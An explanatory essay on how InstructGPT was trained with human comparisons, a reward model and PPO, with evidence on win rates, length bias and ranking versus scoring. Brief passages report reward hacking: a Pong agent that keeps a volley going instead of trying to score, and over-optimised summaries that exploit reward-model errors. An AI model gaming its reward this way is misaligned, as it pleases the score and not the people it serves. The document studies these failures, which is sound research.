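# Why learning a reward model from human comparisons worked for InstructGPT and the models that followed

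## What did InstructGPT do, and what needs explaining?

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI presented in 2022. OpenAI started from GPT-3, an earlier model that wrote fluent text but often failed to do what its users asked, and trained it further on human judgements. Paid workers ranked several answers to the same request from best to worst. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these rankings by giving each answer a score, and OpenAI then trained the language model to write answers that scored highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

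The results changed how companies build language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Four years later, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, describes the same sequence of steps as the standard framework. Researchers still don't agree on why it worked so well with so little human data, and an elementary theoretical argument suggests that training a scoring network first should not help at all.

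### The pretrained model

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives a probability to every token that might come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these:

p(s) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) · …

Pretraining adjusts a language model's parameters on a very large body of text so that the model assigns higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. To generate text, the model samples a token from its distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats.

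Nothing in this procedure refers to instructions. Suppose a user types "Write a friendly note asking my neighbour not to park across my drive". A friendly note is a plausible continuation, but so is another request of the same sort, because on the web such a sentence might well appear in a list of writing exercises. In a real example from Ouyang and colleagues, GPT-3 was given a French request for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece and produced three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote a story. They chose the prompt to illustrate this difference, but did not handpick the outputs.

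### Supervised fine-tuning

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, the labellers, through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and selected them with a screening test. In the first stage, the labellers wrote answers themselves. For the parking prompt, a labeller would write a good note. The model is then trained much as in pretraining, but on requests followed by labellers' answers, so each token of the good note becomes more probable given the request. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate the labellers' answers. It produces what reinforcement-learning researchers call a policy, a rule that gives a probability distribution over possible answers for every prompt.

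The training set held 12,725 prompts. Labellers wrote 11,295 of them, and the other 1,430 came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's test page, the Playground. The total overstates the amount of human writing, because labellers often supplied one instruction with several worked examples, and the team built several training prompts from each by sampling different sets of examples. The answers were also short, averaging 38 tokens for the labellers' prompts and 88 for the customers'. The demonstrations totalled roughly 600,000 tokens, including validation data.

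Ouyang and colleagues trained the SFT model for 16 passes over the data, although its fit to held-out demonstrations began to worsen after one pass. Further passes still raised both the reward model's scores and the labellers' ratings. Predicting what a labeller would write is evidently a different target from producing what a labeller would like, so the team chose the final SFT model by its reward model score.

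### The reward model

In the second stage, labellers ranked answers instead of writing them. OpenAI's models, mostly the SFT models, generated between K = 4 and K = 9 answers to each of 33,207 prompts, 26,584 of which came from customers, and a labeller ranked the answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, because each answer is compared with K−1 others and each pair counts once. Suppose the policy has produced four notes to the neighbour. Note A is friendly and complete, B is polite but preachy, C is rude, and D is a list of further writing exercises. The order A, B, C, D yields six comparisons: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. Ranking nine notes would yield 36 comparisons.

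The rankings in the training set yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before the team dropped ties. These pairs carry less information than their number suggests, because if A beats B and B beats C, the ranking implies that A beats C. Ranking four responses gives six pairs but has only 24 possible outcomes, whereas six independent either-or judgements would have 64.

Because of this dependence, the reward model overfitted within a single pass when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. It memorised the training comparisons and did worse on new ones. Each answer appears in K−1 comparisons, so it could contribute to up to K−1 separate parameter updates, and one pass over the pairs amounted to several passes over the answers. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch, where they contribute to a single update. This also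 saved computation, because the network processes each answer only once, so nine answers need nine evaluations instead of 36.

The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced. The new layer outputs a single number, r(x, y), the score of answer y to prompt x, instead of probabilities for the next token. OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, partly to save computation and partly because training one with 175 billion could be unstable. The same reward model served for policies of every size, including the largest, which had 175 billion parameters. Its starting point seems to have mattered little. The final version began from a GPT-3 model already trained somewhat on public question-answering and reasoning datasets, and OpenAI found similar results when starting from plain GPT-3 or from the SFT model.

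To get from rankings to scores one needs an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If a labeller compares answers a and b to prompt x, the model puts the chance that she prefers a at

P(a preferred to b) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. Training then minimises the loss

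loss = − (1 / [K(K−1)/2]) · E[ log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ) ],

in which a now stands for the answer the labeller preferred and b for the one she rejected. E denotes an average over the labellers' comparisons, and the fraction in front keeps a prompt with 36 pairs from outweighing a prompt with six. The logarithm makes confident mistakes expensive. Suppose the reward model gives the four notes 1.8, 0.9, −0.4 and −2.0. For the pair A and B the predicted chance is σ(0.9), or 71%, and the loss on that pair is 0.34. Had the labeller put B first, the same scores would have cost 1.24, and training would have pushed the two scores towards each other.

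The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and the team set it so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. If the Bradley–Terry assumption holds, the size of a difference determines the odds that a labeller will prefer one response to the other.

### Optimisation with PPO

The third stage needs prompts but no human labels. OpenAI took 31,144 customer prompts, had the policy answer them and the reward model score the answers, and used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to make high-scoring answers more probable. In each round the policy wrote 512 answers. Another network, the value function, estimated what score to expect, and PPO raised the probability of the tokens in answers that scored better than expected and lowered it in those that scored worse. PPO also clips each adjustment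 to limit how much a single round can change the policy. Training ran for 256,000 answers, about eight per prompt.

A policy that pursued the score alone would go wherever the reward model happened to give high numbers, deserved or otherwise. The objective therefore contains a charge for moving away from the model's starting point:

objective = E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] + γ · E[ log π(x′) ]

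Here π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy gives to answer y, and π₀(y | x) is the probability under the reference policy, a frozen copy of the supervised model from which this stage began. The logarithm of their ratio is positive when the answer has become more probable than it used to be. Averaged over the policy's own answers, it equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and for this reason the middle term goes by the name of KL penalty. The number β sets its price. The last term rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary pretraining text x′, with weight γ. Ouyang and colleagues added it because optimisation on customer prompts alone had made the model worse at several public language tests, and the name InstructGPT properly refers to the models trained with it. (The reference policy, incidentally,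 was a different model from the SFT model described above. It had only two passes over the demonstrations, with some pretraining text mixed in.)

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) uses the same penalty and gives two reasons for it. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are somewhat reliable.

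InstructGPT set β at 0.02, which makes the penalty weak. Suppose the policy now writes a fifth note to the neighbour that scores 2.1 and is 22,000 times as probable as it was under the reference policy. The natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10, so the penalty is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, which leaves a reward of 1.9. On the Bradley–Terry scale, 0.2 points correspond to a preference of 55 to 45, so a barely noticeable gain in predicted preference can offset the penalty for a 22,000-fold increase in probability.

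The same point follows from the exact solution. Leaving the pretraining term aside, the policy that maximises the objective is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^( r(x, y) / β ),

a formula that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, give for the general case. The ideal policy takes the reference policy's probabilities and reweights them by the score. It cannot produce an answer to which the reference policy gave no probability, but with β = 0.02 a lead of a tenth of a point multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 150. Real training need not come near this optimum. In a small test where they knew the true reward, Ziegler and colleagues still measured a clear gap after two million samples, about eight times as many as InstructGPT used.

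InstructGPT's training used much less compute than GPT-3's pretraining. Pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion operations per second, sustained for a day), while supervised fine-tuning of the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9 and the PPO stage took 60.

### Where the method came from

Few of these parts were new in 2022. Christiano and colleagues had already learned rewards from human comparisons for simulated robots and Atari games. They used comparisons because people can often recognise behaviour that they can neither demonstrate nor define by a formula. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better one. With about 700 choices, robots did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. With 900 choices, made in less than an hour of human time, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task for which no reward function existed.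 The method was practical because people had to judge only a tiny share of the training experience, and the reward model scored the rest. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, then combined comparisons with demonstrations, so that the agent could start by imitation. Their method beat pure imitation in seven of nine games, but they also ran into reward hacking, in which an agent collects a high score without doing the task.

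Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Their labellers picked the best of four texts, and a KL penalty, borrowed from earlier work on music and dialogue, kept the prose coherent. About 5,000 judgements were enough to make the model continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Summarising was harder, and 60,000 judgements produced a model that mostly copied sentences from the article. Stiennon and colleagues returned to summaries with larger models, 64,832 pairwise comparisons and much closer supervision of the labellers. Their pipeline already had the same three stages as InstructGPT's: supervised fine-tuning, a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, and PPO with a KL penalty. InstructGPT extended the method from a single task to many. Its prompts included whatever customers had typed, from brainstorming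 and fiction to classification and chat.

### Four questions

It is not obvious why comparisons were a usable signal. A ranking records which answers a labeller preferred, but not by how much or why. The labellers had to combine several criteria into one judgement, and because they had not written most of the prompts, they had to guess what the customer wanted. OpenAI collected only one labeller's judgement for most comparisons. When two labellers judged the same answers, they agreed about 73% of the time. A network trained on this data could easily have learned noise, or habits particular to the forty labellers.

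The small amount of human data also needs explaining. Ranking outputs for 33,000 prompts was a lot of work for forty contractors, but it produced a very small dataset by the standards of machine learning. More than 96% of the data was in English, yet InstructGPT often followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about computer code. The labellers can hardly have taught it French or programming, so GPT-3 must already have had much of this competence. Experiments are needed to determine how much it had and exactly what the human data contributed.

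It is also unclear why the score is needed. Labellers had already written good answers, and OpenAI could have paid for more and kept training the model to imitate them. The comparisons can also train the policy directly, as in later methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO). *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that all the reward model's information about preferences comes from the comparisons. By the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, the reward model can lose some of that information but cannot add to it. Generating more answers for the reward model to grade cannot add any either. The paper also proves that, under idealised conditions, training with a reward model and training directly on the comparisons lead to the same policy. In practice, training with a reward model usually works better, so at least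 one of those conditions must fail in a way that affects the result.

The remaining question is why optimising against the reward model did not make the answers worse. A reward model trained on limited data has errors, and a procedure that searches for high scores will find them. Earlier work had this problem. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and kept up the same volley indefinitely. Stiennon and colleagues optimised a summarising policy to different degrees against a fixed reward model. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with labellers' preferences. InstructGPT optimised against the same type of reward model over a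 far wider range of prompts, which left more room for error. With β at 0.02, it is not obvious that the KL penalty alone can explain why labellers liked the result.

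## How large was the gain, and what did it measure?

These questions assume that InstructGPT's answers were much better than GPT-3's. The evidence for this is mostly labellers' preferences, so its strength depends on how OpenAI ran the comparisons and which models it compared.

### The human evaluation

Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Labellers gave each answer an overall mark from 1 to 7 and noted specific faults, such as invented facts. To put many models on one scale, the team measured how often labellers preferred each model's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which they chose as the baseline because it performed near the middle of the group. They also compared some models directly with each other.

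In direct comparisons, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 ± 3% of cases. GPT-3 did better with a few-shot prompt, which puts worked examples before the request to show the model what sort of text should follow, but labellers still preferred InstructGPT in 71 ± 4% of cases. Two researchers had each spent an hour looking for good examples, and the team kept the set that gave GPT-3 the highest reward model scores. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model also kept its lead over the largest GPT-3 when GPT-3 had the few-shot prompt.

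InstructGPT also did better in the labellers' notes on specific faults. Some tasks, such as summarising a document, require the model to use only information in the prompt. On these, InstructGPT invented facts in 21% of its answers and GPT-3 in 41%. InstructGPT followed explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 did.

The test prompts favoured InstructGPT because customers had written them for earlier instruction-following models, whereas people using GPT-3 had learned to phrase requests as text for the model to continue. The team therefore repeated the evaluation with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results barely changed, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

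### Prompting, demonstrations and comparisons

The 85% figure covers everything OpenAI did to GPT-3, including supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations. The test of what the comparisons added is InstructGPT against the SFT model, where labellers preferred InstructGPT in 73.4 ± 2% of cases. When the models were all measured against the same opponent, plain GPT-3 did worst, followed by GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, the SFT model, and the models trained with PPO, which did best.

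The demonstrations had a large effect for such a small dataset. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions, using about a million examples from each, more than 70 times the number of demonstrations. Labellers still preferred the SFT model to the FLAN model about 70% of the time and to the T0 model about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues partly attribute this to the choice of tasks. Public datasets tend to contain tasks with answers that a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers asked for.

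The total gain can't be divided exactly among prompting, demonstrations and comparisons, because win rates don't combine that neatly. InstructGPT beat few-shot GPT-3 71% of the time and the SFT model 73% of the time. Taken alone, these figures would suggest that the demonstrations achieved no more than a good prompt, but the SFT model ranked above few-shot GPT-3 against the common opponent. Results for the FLAN model show a similar mismatch. Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain. InstructGPT beat the SFT model at odds of 2.76 to 1, and the SFT model beat FLAN at 2.36 to 1, so InstructGPT should beat FLAN at 6.5 to 1, or 87% of the time. It actually won 78 ± 4% of the time. A single strength per model describes the results only roughly, because a win rate averages over many kinds of prompt, and one model may be far ahead of another on fiction but level with it on classification.

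*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), an open replication, shows the gain from each stage more clearly. It started from LLaMA, a model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it first on 10,000 demonstrations and then on 10,000 comparisons, which crowdworkers made for about $3,000. Human judges compared each version's answers with those of Davinci003, a later OpenAI model. Plain LLaMA won 6.5% of the time, the SFT version 44.3% and the PPO version 55.1%, so demonstrations added about 38 percentage points and comparisons about 11. More demonstrations did not close the gap, as a version trained on 52,000 of them won only 40.7%. The reward model also helped without further training of the policy. Sampling 1,024 answers from the SFT model and keeping the one the reward model scored highest won 50.7%.

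Some researchers also concluded from OpenAI's commercial models that reinforcement learning might matter less than they had thought. According to Dubois and colleagues, OpenAI had revealed that Davinci003 was the only model in its instruct series trained with PPO, yet its predecessor, Davinci002, already worked very well.

Two years before InstructGPT, Stiennon and colleagues had found a comparable gain on a single task. They asked labellers to compare models' summaries of Reddit posts with summaries the posters had written. In 61% of cases, labellers preferred the summary from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons. They preferred the summary from a supervised model ten times that size in 43% of cases. But the two models differed in the quality of their data as well as in training method. The supervised model had imitated whatever Reddit users wrote, while the comparisons came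 from trained labellers who spent thousands of hours on them. The team could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't establish that comparisons beat demonstrations for the same money.

### Judging by the training criterion

The evaluation measured labellers' preferences, which the training had also optimised. A high win rate therefore shows that the model learned to produce answers labellers prefer. It could also reflect the tastes of those forty people, or an ability to please them largely regardless of whether the answers are right.

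Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the preference for InstructGPT was specific to the labellers who produced its training data. They hired a second group who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. They also divided the original labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy and those of the fifth group with 69.6%. The small difference makes overfitting to individual labellers an unlikely explanation for the preference. However, the second group came from the same two suppliers as the first, so the preference could still reflect habits that workers from those suppliers share.

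Labellers also judged the models by a somewhat different standard in the final evaluation than in training. Their training instructions put helpfulness to the user first, while the final instructions ranked truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks.

Tests that don't rely on preference judgments provide a more independent check. TruthfulQA contains 817 short questions that invite answers based on common myths, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Separately trained models marked each answer as true or false and as informative or not. The results below are for models with 175 billion parameters, and "PPO" means the version trained without additional pretraining text. All figures are percentages except the translation score, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100.

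| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: true | 28.4 | 51.5 | 75.5 | 71.2 |
| TruthfulQA: true and informative | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

Imitating demonstrations nearly doubled the share of true answers, but about half of those answers were uninformative. Almost the entire gain in answers that were both true and informative came after training on the comparisons. This is good evidence that the model learned more from the comparisons than how to please the labellers, though the size of the effect depends on the set-up. When the prompt also told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, InstructGPT scored 31.5% on the combined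 measure and GPT-3 scored 24.2%. Human ratings of the answers are harder to interpret, because Ouyang and colleagues call the improvement small but significant in their results and roughly a doubling in their introduction. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

The other rows show that InstructGPT did not improve on every measure. PPO on customer prompts alone lowered the model's reading comprehension and translation scores by about a third, and mixing in pretraining text recovered only part of the loss. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but no fewer without that request. The large improvement was in giving customers the kind of answer they wanted, which public benchmarks of the time hardly measured.

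### Longer answers

Models trained on comparisons tend to write more, and people often prefer longer answers. In Dubois and colleagues' experiments, the SFT model's answers averaged 278 characters. Choosing the best of 16 by reward model score raised the average to 570, and PPO raised it further. Length can have a large effect on evaluations. Their crowdworkers ranked the small PPO model above ChatGPT, probably because the team had instructed ChatGPT to keep its answers short. In a similar evaluation with automated judges and no such instruction, ChatGPT won 89% of its comparisons and the PPO model won 44%.

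Stiennon and colleagues had already tried to separate length from quality. They estimated that length accounted for about a third of the gap between their 6.7-billion-parameter models trained with and without human feedback. After they controlled for length, labellers still preferred the feedback model's summaries to those written by the Reddit users about 65% of the time. The reward model was still more biased towards length than the labellers were. When people improved a summary in a way that also shortened it, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

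Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found a much larger role for length in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets: WebGPT, with human judgements of answers to general questions; Stack, with preferences inferred from votes on a technical forum; and RLCD, in which a language model generated both the better and the worse answers. They grouped the answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after PPO within each bin. On WebGPT, PPO raised the average reward by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 within the bins, so nearly all the gain came from a shift to longer answers.

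They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked at nothing except length:

reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

Here L is a target length, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT. A 78-token answer scores 0.5, a 156-token answer scores the maximum of 1, and the score falls for longer answers. The last three columns below give win rates against the SFT model, with language models as judges in place of people. For the final column, the team sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest, without using PPO.

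| Dataset | Share of reward gain not explained by length | PPO with reward model | PPO with length formula | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 2% | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 53% | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 27% | 63% | 64% | 52% |

A formula that rewards only length did as well as a reward model trained on thousands of preferences. But the last column shows that the judges cannot have been simply counting words. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens, and answers from the policy trained with the length formula averaged only 118, yet the judges preferred the shorter ones. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty made the difference. Padding and repetition would have moved the policy far from the reference policy, so the way to lengthen an answer with the least penalty was to make it more descriptive. Without the penalty, the length formula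 won only 53% of comparisons on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. On this reading, much of the quality came from the reference policy, and the reward did little more than make its answers fuller.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to InstructGPT. The WebGPT reward model predicted held-out preferences with only 61.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and about 70% for InstructGPT's reward models. If a reward model has learned little besides length, a policy trained on it can't learn much else. The judges were also language models, which may themselves favour length. Stiennon and colleagues' estimate of a third comes from a setup closer to InstructGPT's, with OpenAI's own models, human judges and carefully supervised labellers, though the task tightly limited length.

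A preference for longer answers can be reasonable. InstructGPT's demonstrations were very short, so a model that imitated them may well have left out too much. The instructions for the final evaluation listed overly long or rambling answers as a fault, which gave labellers some reason not to reward padding. But extra length can add nothing. In WebGPT, rescaling the rewards during PPO cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the judges rated the shorter answers about as good as the longer ones.

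### Other shortcuts

Length is the easiest surface feature to measure, but reward models pick up others. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, cite work from 2025 that found reward models overrating formatting and style. Their own experiment asked which features a reward model memorises and which it applies to new cases. They trained the same model on 25 random selections of the data, so that each comparison was part of the training data in 20 runs and absent from the other five. Memorisation is then the difference between two averages:

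memorisation = P(correct choice | pair in training data) − P(correct choice | pair not in training data)

One dataset contained answers from 21 different language models. The feature that best explained the reward model's behaviour was which language model had written each answer. The reward model had learned to recognise the style of popular models and score it highly. This worked on average because people did prefer those models, but it failed on new pairs in which someone had preferred an unpopular model's answer. The reward model also relied too heavily on length and on whether an answer complied with the request. In a second dataset, where all the answers to a prompt came from the same language model, the reward model memorised traits of a separately recruited group of users.

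Verhoeven and colleagues mostly used a small, one-billion-parameter reward model, but a reduced version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions. InstructGPT's labellers mainly ranked answers from SFT models, so its reward model had less opportunity to learn a shortcut based on authorship. The general problem still applies to InstructGPT, though. A rule such as "prefer the answer that complies" is right in most cases, so a policy that follows it will raise its average win rate even if the reward model cannot judge the exceptions.

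There is also some evidence that no single surface feature accounts for people's choices. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models to predict preferences in a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Giving the models explicit measures of length, refusal, toxicity and relevance improved their predictions, but each measure had only a weak effect by itself.

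### Reward models today

Reward models trained on human comparisons remain in use despite these criticisms. Verhoeven and colleagues still describe RLHF, in which they include DPO, as the predominant way to turn a general language model into a chat model. Oprea and Bâra list other uses for reward models, including choosing among candidate answers, filtering and automated evaluation.

Developers now also use other sources of reward alongside reward models learned from human comparisons. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the final result or run the code, which removes the need to predict human preferences. For less clear-cut tasks, developers can write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have a language model grade each answer against it. Program checks would have covered little of InstructGPT's work, because about 57% of its customers' prompts asked for open-ended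 writing or brainstorming, where there is usually no correct result to check.

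## Do people judge answers better than they score or write them?

When no program can check an answer, a person has to judge it, and the developer must decide what to ask that person. OpenAI asked its labellers to compare answers, but it could have asked them to score each answer or only to write answers. A common explanation of InstructGPT's success is that people compare answers more reliably than they score them, and judge answers more easily than they write them. These two claims need separate evidence.

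### The case for comparing

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to measure things that people find hard to put a number on, such as the seriousness of a crime. Someone who can't place an offence on a scale from 1 to 100 can usually say which of two offences is worse. Thurstone's model gives every item a true value, w. The judge perceives this value with some random error and picks the item that seems higher. In the version that Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) use in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, the chance of preferring a to b is

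P(a preferred to b) = Φ( (w_a − w_b) / σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the typical error in the perceived difference. The Bradley–Terry model has the same structure, with the logistic function in place of Φ.

Seeing two answers side by side can make σ smaller. If the judge's errors on the two answers each have standard deviation τ, and the correlation between them is ρ, then

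σ² = 2τ²(1 − ρ).

Suppose the true difference and τ are both 1. If the errors are unrelated, perhaps because the judge reads the answers on different days, she picks the better one 76% of the time. If she reads them together, a misunderstanding of the request or a bad mood will affect her view of both, and much of the error cancels. If the correlation between the errors is 0.8, she picks the better one 94% of the time.

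Scores are also hard to combine across judges. Suppose two labellers, Anna and Ben, mark the four notes to the neighbour from 1 to 7:

| Note | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A (friendly and complete) | 7 | 7 |
| B (polite but preachy) | 6 | 5 |
| C (rude) | 5 | 3 |
| D (a list of writing exercises) | 4 | 1 |

They agree on the order, but Anna uses only the upper part of the scale. If Anna marks D and Ben marks C, D gets 4 and C gets 3, the reverse of what both of them think. Having one labeller mark all the answers to a prompt would prevent this. But a reward model trained to predict the marks would still learn that Anna's prompts received better answers than Ben's, when the only difference was who marked them. A comparison avoids both problems, because a labeller's generosity affects both answers equally and so doesn't change which one they prefer.

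Another remedy is to subtract each labeller's average from her marks and divide the results by the standard deviation of her marks. Anna's and Ben's marks then both become 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The Conference on Machine Translation, which runs an annual contest between translation systems, had long asked assessors to rank competing translations. In 2017 it switched its official results to direct scores on a 100-point scale, standardised each assessor's scores in this way and screened out unreliable assessors. So direct scoring can also work. The contest's task was easier than a reward model's, however, because it needed only an average for each system, so errors on single sentences largely cancelled out. A reward model has to tell apart individual answers to the same prompt.

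Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons partly because people gave them more consistently than scores. They also used simulated feedback to test whether comparisons were easier to learn from. On the robot tasks, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores, probably because the rewards varied so much in size. On the Atari games, where they had already limited the size of the rewards, neither method was consistently better. The advantage on the robot tasks doesn't come from human judgement, since the feedback was simulated, and better scaling of the scores might remove it.

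### What experiments found

If people compared two items by scoring each one first, scores would be at least as informative as comparisons. Subtracting one score from the other would give the comparison, which by the data processing inequality can't hold more information than the scores. Shah and colleagues tested this assumption about how people compare items on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. They recruited 100 workers for each of seven tasks, randomly assigned them to compare or score items, and converted the scores into comparisons.

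In the table, error is the share of wrong answers for the first five tasks. The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their error is how often workers disagreed with each other. Times are median completion times.

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
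| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster on every task and more accurate on all but one. The exception, judging taglines, weakens the case for this explanation of InstructGPT because it is the task most like InstructGPT's own. Workers judged the taglines on originality, clarity and relevance, and they disagreed almost as often as they would have by chance, whichever method they used. The largest gains came from circles and piano notes, which differ along a single physical dimension.

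Shah and colleagues prove that error shrinks at the same rate for scores and comparisons as judgements accumulate, even though a score can take many values and a comparison gives at most one bit. If judges spread n judgements evenly over d items, the average squared error per item is σ_c² · d/n for scores, where σ_c is the typical error of one score. For comparisons it is σ² · d/n multiplied by a factor that depends on the noise and on how widely the items differ in quality. The choice between them therefore depends on how noisy a single judgement is, not on the developer's budget. The proof bounds the factor without fixing it, so there is no exact threshold at which comparing becomes better.

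Scores and comparisons can also measure slightly different things. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people scored answers from a 7-billion-parameter language model from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose between pairs of the same answers, with ties allowed. The two methods disagreed on about 60% of the pairs. In most of these cases, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, which happened in 45% of the 500 pairs. The methods picked opposite winners in 14% of pairs and the same winner in 27%. Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people, since a single annotator's choices matched the majority choice of three others only 63% of the time. Some also seems to come from whether people are asked to score or compare. In one case, people who compared two answers liked the denser one and found the other dull, while people who scored them marked the denser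 one down for being dense and for not following the instructions.

Bansal and colleagues found that comparisons were clearly better than scores for training a reward model, but only when people also evaluated the results by comparison. They trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the results with those of Davinci003, the original model won 33.9% of the time, rising to 39.2% when the reward model trained on scores picked its answers and 45.1% when the one trained on comparisons did. When people scored the results instead, the two methods gained about the same, 5.0 points for scores and 4.3 for comparisons. Collecting the comparisons cost $600, against $150 for the scores, because five answers make ten pairs and the team asked GPT-3.5 about each pair in both orders. OpenAI's labellers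 avoided most of this cost by ranking all the answers to a prompt together.

Developers have mostly stayed with comparisons. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), it is common practice to train on rankings and keep ratings, if at all, as supplementary information. In some early work, Anthropic asked labellers to record the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but reduced it to a simple choice for training the reward model. There is reasonable evidence that comparisons are faster and avoid the problem of differing scales, but much weaker evidence that people judge the quality of writing more accurately when they compare. OpenAI never published a version of InstructGPT trained on ratings, which could have settled the question.

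### Judging and writing

The claim that people judge answers better than they write them is older than InstructGPT. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed learning rewards from human feedback as a general way to make AI systems do what their users want. The proposal relied on the explicit assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

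*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta's paper on a family of its models, uses this idea to explain the company's results. Labellers vary in how well they write, and a model that imitates their answers learns from the weak ones as well as the good ones. The skill of even the best labellers limits what it can learn by imitation. When labellers compare the model's answers instead, they can recognise a better one even if none of them would have written it. The paper compares this to art, which people can appreciate and criticise without being artists. Lambert likewise calls the ease of telling a good answer from a bad one a core intuition for why preference data works so well. He adds that the chosen answer need not be correct, since a labeller only has to pick the better of the answers she is shown.

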